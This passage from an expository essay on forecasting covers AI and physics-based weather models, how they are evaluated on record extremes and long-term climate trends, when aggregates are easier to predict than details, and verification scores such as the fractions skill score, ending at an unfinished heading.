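GenCast blurs very little and still has the fault, so blurring cannot be the only explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the blurring explanation directly in their simplified atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error goal, varying only the detail in the training data. The networks trained on every variable at very short intervals showed rapid growth of tiny errors, so squared error alone does not remove the butterfly effect. The most detailed data also made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

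Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its developers released four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew more like they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, compared with 9.3 days with the 24-hour one. Finer data may not be the only reason for the drop, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds some error. This network's error growth was also not fully realistic, since the fastest growth did not always occur where rain was falling.

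In another test, Hassanzadeh's team trained a network to run the weather backwards. Its reconstructions of large pressure patterns were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, while forecasts from a network of the same design were useful up to 9.1 days ahead. Physical equations cannot be run backwards like this, because friction smooths out small motions when time runs forwards and amplifies them explosively when time runs backwards. The network had learned a system in which small motions matter less than they do in the atmosphere. Such a system can follow the large-scale weather well for a week without having the atmosphere's other properties.

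### Forecasts of record heat

A network that averages over possible futures should rarely forecast record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues tested this globally in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, 2026). According to a summary by Wessel and colleagues, the learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat.

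Wessel's team objects that the comparison was unequal. The usual physics-based benchmark is HRES, a single high-resolution run of the ECMWF model. That run forecasts one possible future, whereas the network's output is an average of many possible futures.

Suppose the local record is 38 °C, and each of 100 days has a 20 per cent chance of reaching 40 °C and an 80 per cent chance of reaching 35 °C. The network forecasts the average, 36 °C, so it never forecasts a record. A physical run that picks one of the two outcomes with the right odds forecasts about 20 records, and about four of them fall on the 20 days when a record occurs. Anyone who checks only those 20 days will prefer the physical run, because the network forecast none of the records. Over all 100 days, though, the physical run's average squared error is 8, compared with 4 for the network.

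*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found the same pattern in real forecasts. HRES predicted records much more often than the learned models. It usually ranked higher when the test covered only extremes that had happened, while the learned models generally ranked higher when false alarms counted more than misses. All the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information, and most of the differences in ranking came from poor calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically recalibrated the forecasts to make the comparison fair. GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

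Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because every system then forecasts a range of outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The learned ensembles came from WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, which is based on GenCast. The last column of the table is for forecasts three days ahead, and a value of 1 is ideal.

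| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39 to 45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF after statistical correction | 9 to 16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9 to 17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11 to 21% | about 0.95 |

The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, so many of the original misses came from an ensemble that was too narrow. But the correction made it forecast records too often, whereas the learned ensembles gave roughly the right odds. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most of the variables and lead times it examined.

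Networks can forecast a local record partly because similar weather has occurred elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence of this from Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. They also cite failures with tropical cyclones unlike any in the training data, so good results for heat in one year do not show that networks can forecast every kind of extreme. The *Science Advances* result still applies to the single map from a network trained on squared error, which will usually understate a record.

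### Decades of climate from models trained on hours

A ten-day forecast ends before small, persistent errors can build up into a false climate. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) tested models over decades. One of the models, ACE2, is entirely learned and was trained on six-hour steps. Another, NeuralGCM, uses physical equations for large-scale air movements and a neural network for everything smaller, and was trained on runs of six hours to five days.

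The researchers ran each model 37 times, with starting dates ten days apart in 1980, and calculated trends from 1981 to 2014. They counted a model as matching a trend if the ERA5 trend lay within the middle 90 per cent of the trends from the model's runs. For comparison, they used physics-based models of the atmosphere and land.

All the models received observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also received incoming sunlight, and ACE2 received the global carbon dioxide level. NeuralGCM received no information about greenhouse gases, and neither learned model received any about aerosols. The predictions were therefore conditional on the inputs supplied. The air in NeuralGCM could warm because the sea beneath it was warming, but the model could not have predicted that the sea would warm.

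| Trend, 1981 to 2014 | Physics-based models | NeuralGCM | ACE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster warming in the Arctic | matched | matched | matched |
| Warming high above the tropics | too strong | matched | matched |
| Hottest day of the year, western Europe | matched | matched | matched |
| Hottest day, midwestern United States | too strong | matched | missed |
| Hottest day, southwestern United States | matched | too weak | too weak |
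| Drying air, southwestern United States | missed | missed | missed, but closest |
| Drying air, southern South America | missed | missed | matched |

The paper's summary lists the southwestern heat trend as a failure of the physics-based models too, but its detailed results show that these models match the trend. The table uses the detailed results.

The learned models did at least as well as the physics-based ones on most of these trends, although they were trained only to make short forecasts. ACE2 also best reproduced how warming varied with height in the middle latitudes, even though it contains no equations of motion. Rucker and colleagues suggest that learning from observed weather helped both models avoid errors in the simplified formulas that physics-based models use for rising moist air.

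Several features of the test made it easier. The Arctic result probably depends largely on the sea temperatures and ice that the researchers supplied. NeuralGCM had trained on weather from the whole period, and ACE2 on more than half of it, though both performed about as well in years outside their training data. Developers also often train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best long-term averages, so long-run statistics can influence the choice of model even if they are not used in training.

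The models failed mostly in small regions and near the ground. This may be partly because neither model represents soil moisture, which affects both heat and humidity. Blurring may also contribute, since in both models the temperature of the hottest day in the Midwest varied too little from year to year. Rucker and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but did not test them.

To keep NeuralGCM stable, the researchers also had to hold the planet's average surface pressure fixed, because the model's equations of motion drift over a long run. This aggregate reflects the total weight of the air, which hardly changes, but the model could not maintain it without that constraint.

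### Flat lines, loops and runaway values

The same problem appears well beyond weather. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) compared general forecasting models with models designed to reconstruct the system behind the data. The data included electricity use, traffic, weather and brain activity. The researchers ran each model for 10,000 steps and compared the long-run statistics of its output with those of the real data.

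The general forecasting models' predictions typically flattened out or grew without limit. Some large pre-trained models, such as Chronos, fell into a repeating loop because they tend to copy stretches of their input. A chaotic system can do none of these things, because it stays within bounds and never exactly repeats. Forecasts from the models built for reconstruction had much more realistic statistics. Over short periods, they were often about as accurate as the others' forecasts, and more accurate on some data sets.

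DynaMix, one of the reconstruction models, has about one ten-thousandth as many adjustable values as Chronos and was trained on simulations of only 34 systems. Durstewitz and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the size or design of the network. Durstewitz and Hemmer developed DynaMix, and the paper is an argument for their approach, so independent comparisons would be useful.

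### Training on where the system goes

Researchers know the true equations of simple chaotic systems and can generate enough data to check a model's long-run statistics. In *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures*, Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026) used such systems to test a different training goal. They divided the observed states into cells and counted how often the system moved from each cell to every other cell in one time step. They then trained a network to move between cells with similar frequencies. These frequencies determine how much time the system spends in each cell over the long run.

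The training data for Lorenz's three equations were 500 noisy pairs of states, 0.05 time units apart. The researchers also tested a five-variable system that Lorenz devised later. The long-run mismatch in the table is how far the states in a long run would have to move to match the true distribution.

| System and training goal | Error after one step | Long-run mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Three equations, individual states | 0.60 | 19.65 |
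| Three equations, movements between cells | 0.51 | 5.38 |
| Five variables, individual states | 0.34 | 6.53 |
| Five variables, movements between cells | 0.09 | 2.78 |

Matching the movements improved both the short forecasts and the statistics. Noise can distort what a network learns when it has to fit every state separately, but counts over many states average out much of it. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers stopped training when each goal's error had fallen to 2 per cent of its initial value, which may not be an equivalent stopping point for different goals.

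Matching only the time spent in each cell can make short forecasts much worse. A copy of Lorenz's system that ran twice as fast would spend the same share of its time in each part of the attractor as the original, but its forecasts would soon be wrong. Huang and colleagues found a similar failure with real sea surface temperatures, reduced to four main patterns. They trained on 449 months and tested on the next 50. The average one-step error was about 118 when they matched only the time in each cell and 26 when they matched the movements. *Learning Chaos in a Linear Way* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the same general warning and adds that the true long-run distribution is often hard to estimate from the available data.

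With clean data, the extra goals may bring little benefit. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) added noise of 1, 5 or 10 per cent to data from three chaotic systems and compared ordinary training with two methods that also take statistics into account. Ordinary training was competitive on both short forecasts and long-run statistics at the lowest noise level, but fell behind on both as the noise increased.

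Of the two statistical methods, DySLIM, which matches the overall distribution of states, had slightly better long-run statistics. Ko's method, which tracks how small groups of neighbouring states spread out or draw together, was much better at reproducing the rates at which small errors grow, and about as good at short forecasts. A model can therefore have nearly the right averages and still be a poor guide to when its forecasts will fail.

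Using a system's known equations in training can also help. Chiang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Physics is the Best Teacher*, trained networks to take large steps through five chaotic systems. Adding the true equations to the training reduced the average error after five Lyapunov times (5/λ) from 0.46 to 0.28 and improved the long-run statistics. But a network trained only on data reached 0.27 by taking ten times as many steps, so in this test the equations mainly saved computing time.

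### Randomness scored as a probability forecast

Brolly's proof points to another remedy. If squared error penalises a model for varied forecasts, researchers can let the model produce several random forecasts and use a score that rewards the right amount of variety. Brolly uses the energy score, for which lower values are better:

score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

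In the town example, a constant forecast of 15 °C is always 5 degrees from the outcome, so it scores 5. Random forecasts of 10 and 20 are also 5 degrees from the outcome on average, since half are right and half are off by 10. They differ from one another by 5 degrees on average, and subtracting half of that gives a score of 2.5. The random forecasts, which have the right odds, now score better than the constant one, whereas their squared error was twice as large.

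Brolly tested the idea on a simplified model of large-scale turbulence in the atmosphere and ocean. A coarse version of the model leaves out small eddies, so Brolly used neural networks to correct for their missing effect. One type of network always gave the same correction for the same state, and the other added a random element. Brolly trained both on 100 years of simulated data, over periods ranging from a single two-hour step to several weeks, and then ran the coarse model with each for another 100 years.

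The model broke down before the 100 years were over if the fixed correction was trained on periods of less than 4 days, or the random one on less than 2. Longer periods prevented this but made the fixed correction smooth away small eddies. It did best with periods of about 24 days, but its error in the distribution of energy across eddy sizes was still 0.056, compared with 0.0037 for the best random correction and 0.229 with no correction. Brolly averages squared logarithms, so these figures correspond to typical errors of about 27, 6 and 61 per cent in the energy at each scale.

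The random correction had better energy scores than the fixed one at every lead time from 1 to 30 days, so its better statistics did not make short forecasts worse. Part of that advantage arises because the score rewards realistic spread, which a fixed correction cannot provide. WeatherNext2 was trained on a closely related score that treats one variable at a time, and its odds for record heat were close to correct. But tiny errors can still grow too slowly in an ensemble with good odds a few days ahead, as they do in GenCast, so developers have to check error growth separately.

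## When an aggregate is easier to predict than the detail

Only some aggregates are easy to predict. Climate models projected global warming well, and the Dalmarnock simulations predicted the average smoke temperature much more accurately than the temperature at any one place. But nearly every team failed to predict the fire's power, which is also an aggregate. How predictable an aggregate is depends on how the parts of the system affect one another and what else controls their sum, and a forecaster can check much of this in advance.

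### Errors that cancel

Suppose a forecaster predicts the temperature at N places and then averages the forecasts. The error at each place is zero on average and has a variance of s², and r is the correlation between the errors at any two places. The variance of the error in the average is then:

(s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the errors and dividing by N². The square contains N terms that average s², one for each place, and N(N − 1) cross terms that average r × s².

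The typical error of the average is the square root of this variance. With 1,000 places and independent errors, it is 0.03s, so the average is about thirty times as accurate as a single forecast. If the correlation r between errors is 0.1, the typical error is 0.32s, about the same as for ten places with independent errors. A correlation this small is hard to see in a plot of the errors at one place against those at another.

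| Correlation between errors | Average of 100 | Average of 1,000 | Average of any larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10s | 0.03s | falls towards 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.14s | 0.10s | never below 0.10s |
| 0.1 | 0.33s | 0.32s | never below 0.32s |

The table suggests a test for correlated errors. If averages over 1,000 places are hardly more accurate than averages over 100, the errors are probably correlated, and adding places will not help. The same formula explains why averaging 12 similar climate models improves accuracy so little.

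The error in a total of N values is N times the error in their average. If 1,000 places have independent errors of typical size s, the total is typically wrong by about 32s. Adding more places makes the total's error smaller as a percentage but larger in absolute terms, which matters to an insurer who has to pay the whole sum.

The same rule applies to averages over time, with stretches of time in place of locations. In Lorenz's three equations, the starting state stops mattering after a few dozen time units, so a run of 10,000 units contains at least a few hundred nearly independent stretches. Chaos therefore helps, because a system whose past mattered for longer would need a longer run to give an equally steady average.

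### Totals that something else controls

The correlation can also be negative. If ten people share £100, whatever one person gains the others lose, and the average is £10 however they divide the money. In the formula, r is then −1/(N − 1), which makes the variance of the average zero. Conservation of energy has a similar effect on the climate. Winds and currents only move heat around, so errors in predicting them largely cancel in the planet's total energy budget.

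A conservation law determines a total only if the forecaster knows what goes in and what comes out. Lorenz pointed out that even an irregular series may be highly predictable if a known outside influence drives it. He added that in nature, an irregular influence is itself unpredictable far enough ahead. So a forecaster who relies on a constraint also needs a way to predict the input. At Dalmarnock, nobody could predict the fire's power before flashover, but afterwards the air supply limited it, and hand calculations were enough to predict it.

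### Results that repeat

Some totals come out the same every time an experimenter sets up the same conditions. The physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded from this, in *Inferential Scattering* (1993), that any detail that differs between repetitions must be irrelevant to a reproducible result. A forecaster can therefore leave that detail out.

Jaynes's example was the quart of water he heated every morning for coffee. Two numbers, the heat supplied and the heat capacity, are enough to predict how much the water warms, without a full calculation that follows every molecule of the water, the pot and the burner. The water absorbs about 72 kilocalories and needs about 0.9 for each degree, so it warms by 80 °C.

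The molecules are arranged differently every morning, because the pot stands in a slightly different place and the voltage is a little different. Jaynes estimated how many arrangements are compatible with the final temperature, and how many could have resulted from one exactly specified history of heating. The first number is larger by a factor of e raised to the power 6.5 × 10²⁵. Someone could heat the water daily for millions of times the age of the universe and almost certainly never get the same arrangement twice. The final temperature is the same each time, so it cannot depend on the arrangement.

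A forecaster can use the principle to identify which of the things that varied can be ignored, but not whether things that stayed constant can be. Someone who had only boiled water at sea level might conclude that it always boils at 100 °C, but on a 3,000-metre mountain it boils at about 90 °C. A result can also be reproducible without anyone knowing how to calculate it. The two Dalmarnock flats reached flashover within ten seconds of each other, but no model predicted the time.

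Jaynes built a much broader method on this idea. Among all probability distributions that agree with the known averages, the forecaster chooses the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means the most spread out. *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production* treats a failure of the method as a sign that the forecaster left out a constraint. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) that the method works in physics as a short cut for calculations about very large samples, but is a poor general rule for drawing conclusions from data. His criticism does not affect the coffee example, which depends only on the result having repeated.

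### Why interacting parts can behave like coin tosses

Averaging works best when the parts are independent, but the parts of a complex system constantly interact. In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Strevens asked why simple statistics so often describe such systems anyway.

One of his examples is a population of rabbits. Each has a 25 per cent chance of being eaten in a month, half the survivors are female, and each surviving female has two young. If there are 10,000 rabbits, about 7,500 survive and have 7,500 young between them, so the population grows by half.

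This calculation assumes that a rabbit's chance of being eaten does not depend on where each rabbit is, though it may depend on large-scale facts such as the number of foxes. It also assumes that the deaths are statistically independent. Strevens admits that both assumptions look false, since a rabbit that starts the day next to a fox is in more danger, and what happens to one rabbit affects others. If the deaths are independent, the number eaten is 2,500 give or take about 43, but a correlation of 0.1 between deaths widens that margin to about 1,370.

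To explain why the assumptions can hold, Strevens considers a tossed coin whose spin speed alone determines how it lands. As the speed increases, the result alternates between heads and tails in narrow bands of equal width. If each band is one turn per second wide and a person's tosses range from 15 to 25 turns per second, the range contains five bands of heads and five of tails. Even if the likelihood of a speed rises steadily from zero at 15 turns per second to its maximum at 25, one side will come up only 55 per cent of the time. If the coin stays in the air ten times as long, the bands become ten times narrower and the split is 50.5 to 49.5. The longer flight therefore makes the proportion of heads easier to predict, even though it makes a single toss harder to predict.

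Strevens uses the term microconstancy to mean that every small range of starting conditions contains about the same share of conditions that lead to a given outcome. Any reasonably smooth spread of starting conditions then gives nearly the same probability of that outcome. If the lives of rabbits are like this, tiny changes in where the rabbits start determine which of them die but hardly affect how many.

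Microconstancy can also keep outcomes independent when the parts collide. Suppose two spinning coins hit each other in the air. How each one lands depends on both speeds, but knowing that the first landed heads still barely helps to predict the second. Strevens plots one coin's speed against the other's. Without a collision, the pairs of speeds that make both coins land the same way up form one colour of a chessboard pattern. A collision tilts or bends the board, but each colour still fills about half of every small area. This works as long as the collision's effect is close to linear over small differences in speed.

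It is less certain how far the argument applies to real systems. The 2005 paper refers readers to Strevens's earlier book, *Bigger than Chaos*, for the claim that the parts of complex systems are microconstant. Strevens concedes that the condition on collisions is largely a matter of faith for predators and prey. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, found the book's derivations sketchy, especially for the rabbits. He doubts that anyone could derive population laws from laws about individual animals, since no precise laws govern a rabbit and no ecosystem is isolated. He suggests treating the probabilities as a way to describe robust patterns, which need only be approximately right.

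Forecasters need to distinguish interactions that leave the parts' fates nearly independent from those that link them. Chance meetings with foxes may leave rabbits' fates independent enough for the number of deaths to behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. An epidemic links their fates, because each sick rabbit makes its neighbours more likely to fall ill. A forecaster can look for such links in past records, without any theory of rabbits, by checking whether the monthly toll varies by about 43, as it would if the deaths were independent, or by hundreds.

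### A bias that all the parts share

Averaging does not reduce an error that every measurement shares. If 1,000 thermometers all read half a degree too high, in addition to their independent errors, their average will be about half a degree too high. Averaging makes the result more precise, and so more convincing, without correcting the shared error. Because the shared error shifts every reading by the same amount, it doesn't show up in the scatter between thermometers and can only be detected by comparison with an independent measurement.

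A constant bias cancels when one value is subtracted from another. Thermometers that read half a degree too high both before and after a warming of one degree will still measure the warming correctly. So a model can sometimes predict a change in an average better than the average itself, but the forecaster has to show that the bias stays constant.

### Totals that depend on the largest event

Fires, earthquakes and financial losses come in very unequal sizes. A power law is a common description of such events. In its simplest form, the share of events larger than x is:

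1/xᵃ, for x of at least 1

Very large events are more common when the exponent a is smaller. One event in 1,000 is larger than 10 when a is 3, larger than 100 when a is 1.5, and larger than about 530 when a is 1.1.

The average size is a/(a − 1) if a is above 1. The largest fraction p of events contributes a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the long-run total. The table gives this share for the largest thousandth of events. Its last column shows the factor by which the number of independent events must increase to halve the typical error of their mean.

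| Exponent a | Average size | Share of the total from the largest thousandth | Increase in events that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% | about 2,000 times |

With an exponent of 1.1, more than half the long-run total comes from events so large that a record of 1,000 events would typically contain only one, and might well contain none. Most records therefore give too low an average, which a single new event can raise sharply. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average never settles. At 0.5, the total is typically only a few times as large as the largest event, however many events there are.

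Real events have a maximum size (a fire cannot burn more than the forest), so the true average is finite. But this helps a forecaster only if the record is long enough to include events near that maximum. A simple check is whether the largest event's share of the total falls as the record grows. If it doesn't, the forecaster may do better to predict something else, such as the number of events above a certain size. A huge fire and a moderate one each add one to that count, so one extreme event cannot dominate it. The count may still be hard to predict, for instance if one storm starts many fires.

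### Thresholds and more than one regime

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who each join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter instead needs two, the first person riots alone. The average number needed rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so an observer who knew that average almost exactly could still be wrong about the number of rioters by 99.

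Thresholds like these do little harm to a prediction if the system is far from them. If ten people in the crowd were willing to start on their own, changing one person's number would hardly matter. A modeller can check whether a system is near a threshold by changing the inputs slightly, within their uncertainty, and seeing whether the total jumps. The simulated forest fires were hardest to predict near the point where a few cells determined whether the fire crossed the grid.

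Some systems can also settle into different long-run patterns under the same inputs. In 1975 Lorenz called a system transitive if its equations lead to one stable set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if they allow two or more. In an intransitive system, chance may determine which set lasts forever. His three equations are intransitive for the narrow range of heating in which chaotic motion and steady overturning can both persist.

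Lorenz's almost intransitive systems are technically transitive but stay in one regime for a long time. The term applies when the delay has no obviously slow cause, such as the ocean. Laboratory experiments with fluid in a rotating pan produced examples in which the flow sometimes shifted very slowly between patterns. Lorenz mentioned a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are two such regimes of the Earth's climate.

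Imagine a climate that switches at random between two regimes, one averaging 10 °C and the other 20 °C, and stays in each for 1,000 years on average. Its long-run average is 15 °C, but 97 per cent of 30-year periods contain no switch, so their averages are close to 10 or 20 °C. Even a 10,000-year average would typically differ from 15 °C by about 1.5 degrees. The present regime is therefore a much better guide to the next 30 years than the long-run average. Shalizi gives a similar warning about certain models of random networks, in which the expected value lies between two likely outcomes and is itself very unlikely.

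Changes of regime also make experiments harder to interpret. Lorenz noted that a researcher studying how sea temperatures affect the weather may mistake a spontaneous change of regime for an effect of the sea, or miss a real effect because a change of regime cancelled it. Simple models cannot easily show whether the real climate is transitive or intransitive, since a small change in a poorly known constant can turn a transitive model into an intransitive one.

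### A change in conditions

A regularity can hold for decades and then fail when its causes change. The rabbit population grows by half each month if a quarter of the rabbits are eaten. If more foxes arrive and each rabbit's risk of being eaten rises to a half, growth stops, and at 60 per cent the population shrinks by a fifth each month. The expected total has changed, even though the deaths may be as independent as before and the actual total may stay just as close to the expected one.

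A good fit to past data is weak evidence about conditions outside the range of those data, however much data there is. Lorenz raised this problem for climate models that use a region's average temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. Researchers had fitted the formula to standard weather observations, all from the present warm period between ice ages. It might describe those observations well and still be wrong about an ice age. Forecasters therefore need to know why a regularity holds, or at least whether future inputs will stay within the range in which they have seen it hold.

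### Eight versions of the same music market

Researchers in physics can often repeat an experiment or run a model many times, but social history happens only once, so it is hard to know which of its features would recur. Nineteenth-century statisticians found that the numbers of marriages, suicides and undeliverable letters stayed much the same from year to year, and some hoped for a "social physics". In *bigger than chaos*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Strevens said this hope had proved premature and that whether the same probability methods suit social systems is a "great unsolved question".

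In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to run the same social process more than once. They set up a website where 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

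The experimenters randomly divided the participants who saw these counts among eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. The first of two experiments showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made other people's choices more noticeable.

In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally among songs in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and inequality was higher in the second experiment than in the first. The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all. More appealing songs also did better on average. The team measured a song's appeal by its popularity among people who saw no counts, and found that the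 most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. Apart from those limits at the top and bottom, a song of given appeal could have almost any level of success. The researchers measured this by comparing each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. The differences were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, and they grew in the second experiment. The most appealing songs varied most in their share of downloads, while middling songs varied most in rank.

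A song's number of downloads is the sum of many people's choices, an aggregate that was hard to predict because the choices were not independent. The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how this can happen. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this 1,000 times. The proportion of red in any one urn soon settles down, but at a different value in each urn, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The correlation between any two draws is one third, so by the variance formula the proportion of red draws typically differs from one half by 0.29. With independent draws it would differ by only 0.016.

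Someone who watched a single urn settle at a steady proportion might conclude that the result had been inevitable. Salganik and colleagues make a similar point about hit songs. The more people see of one another's choices, the more they appear to agree on what is good, so success looks predictable in retrospect, but it becomes harder to predict in advance. The researchers suspect that this unpredictability, rather than poor judgement of songs, is why experts fail to pick hits.

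*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' popularity counts so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This supports the explanation that early counts steer later choices.

The artificial market was much simpler than a real one. It had few songs and no advertising or reviews, and participants could not discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would probably make hits even less predictable. Inequality increased in every world, while the most popular songs differed between worlds, but the experiment does not show that anyone could have calculated the amount of inequality in advance.

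### When the detail is the easier target

Some trajectories are far more predictable than most averages. Astronomers can predict to within seconds when the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 will begin in Luxor. The number of tourists who will watch it there is an aggregate, but nobody can predict it nearly as accurately. The eclipse is predictable because the motions of the Earth and Moon nearly repeat, few other forces disturb them, and errors in their positions grow extremely slowly. Lorenz likewise separated the regular daily and yearly cycles from the rest of the weather, because they can be predicted well by extending them forwards.

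A detail can also be easier to predict than an aggregate when the forecast for the detail covers a much shorter time. A forecaster who sees a band of rain on radar ten kilometres from a town can often predict that it will rain there within the hour. The town's total rainfall for next summer is much harder to predict. Errors in the position of the rain have little time to grow within an hour, while next summer's total depends on storms that have not formed yet and may come largely from a few downpours.

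## How to judge a forecast quantity by quantity

Either the detail or the aggregate can be easier to predict, so a forecaster may deserve trust on one quantity and none on another. For a fair test, the forecaster has to state in advance the quantity, the area and period it covers, the lead time, and any assumed inputs. Otherwise people can argue afterwards about whether the forecast came true.

Even for a whole hurricane season, one quantity can be above average while others are below. In November 2025, NOAA (2025), the US weather and ocean agency, described that year's Atlantic season as near-normal. Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers (2025) used NOAA's own definition and called it above normal in *Summary of 2025 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*. That definition depends on accumulated cyclone energy, which adds up the squares of the storms' wind speeds every six hours and so combines their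 strength and duration. The energy was 8 per cent above average, but the number of named storms was 10 per cent below average and the number of hurricanes 31 per cent below. A forecast of "an active season" would have been right about the energy but wrong about the numbers of named storms and hurricanes.

Judging a missed forecast requires knowing which inputs it assumed. A wrong assumption about emissions doesn't count against a climate model, but a wrong El Niño prediction does count against a hurricane outlook, because predicting El Niño is part of the forecaster's job.

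### Choosing something to beat

An average error of two degrees would be excellent for a temperature forecast ten days ahead and poor for one an hour ahead. The skill score takes account of this by comparing the forecast with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (error of forecast / error of reference)

As with the old climate projections, a perfect forecast scores 1 and one no better than the reference scores 0.

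A worthless forecast can look good when it is compared with a reference that is easy to beat. Suppose the daily temperature in a town has a variance of 50 around its annual average, of which 40 comes from the seasons and 10 from day-to-day weather. A forecast that always gives the normal temperature for the time of year has an average squared error of 10. Its skill is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8 if the reference is the annual average, even though it uses only the date. The skill falls to zero if the reference is the normal temperature for the time of year. A fair reference is the best forecast that anyone could easily make without the model. For tomorrow's temperature it may be today's, and for a climate that is already warming it may be a continuation of the trend.

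Errors can also cancel inside a score. *Representation and evaluation of wildfire propagation simulations* (Filippi, Mallet and Nader, 2013) describes a score that compares simulated and observed burned areas in sectors around the ignition point. An imperfect simulation can get the ideal value of 1 if it overestimates the burned area in some directions and underestimates it in others.

### A rainstorm in the wrong cell

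Imagine a row of 20 grid cells, each 5 kilometres wide. A storm drops 20 millimetres of rain on the tenth cell and leaves the others dry. One forecaster predicts the same storm but puts it in the eleventh cell. Another predicts no rain at all, and a third hedges by predicting 10 millimetres in both the tenth and eleventh cells.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Error in total rain (mm) |
|---|---|---|
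| 20 mm, one cell away | 800 | 0 |
| No rain | 400 | 20 |
| 10 mm in each of two cells | 200 | 0 |

The first forecaster receives a penalty of 400 for missing the rain in the tenth cell and another 400 for the false alarm in the eleventh. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. With "no rain" as the reference, the skill is 1 − 800/400 = −1, even though the forecaster got the storm's existence, size and strength exactly right. The hedged forecast scores better, and the same incentive makes some learned weather models blur storms.

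Scores based on overlap have a similar problem. In a test by Filippi and colleagues, a fire simulated from a distant ignition point scored zero on three of their measures. They point out that poor information about the wind or the ignition point can shift or rotate a simulated fire even when the model correctly represents how fires spread.

Neighbourhood scores allow for small displacements. Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean of the Met Office proposed a widely used one, the fractions skill score, in 2008:

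FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

To calculate it, one centres a window on each cell in turn. F is the fraction of cells in the window where forecast rain exceeds a chosen amount, O is the fraction where actual rain exceeds that amount, and Σ is the sum over all windows.

With windows of one cell, the displaced storm still scores zero, because the top and bottom of the fraction are both 2. With windows of three cells, the real storm makes O one third in the windows centred on cells 9, 10 and 11, and the forecast storm makes F one third in those centred on cells 10, 11 and 12. F and O differ only in the windows centred on cells 9 and 12, so the top is 2/9. The bottom is 6/9, so the score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

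| Window | Storm one cell away | Storm four cells away | No rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell (5 km) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cells (15 km) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cells (25 km) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 9 cells (45 km) | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0 |

Roberts and Lean treated a forecast as useful at scales where the score exceeds 0.5 + f/2, where f is the fraction of the whole area that gets rain. Here f is one twentieth, so the threshold is 0.525. The forecast that is one cell out becomes useful at 15 kilometres, and the one that is four cells out becomes useful at 45. A manager of a large river basin could use either forecast, but neither would help someone deciding whether to cover a cricket pitch, so the double penalty is fair when judging the forecasts for that decision.

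Widening the window makes the test easier. Once the window covers the whole map, the score depends only on how much of the map gets rain, so a forecaster can put the storm anywhere without affecting the score. The window should therefore match the user's needs, and whoever does the scoring should choose it before seeing the results.

### Scoring a probability

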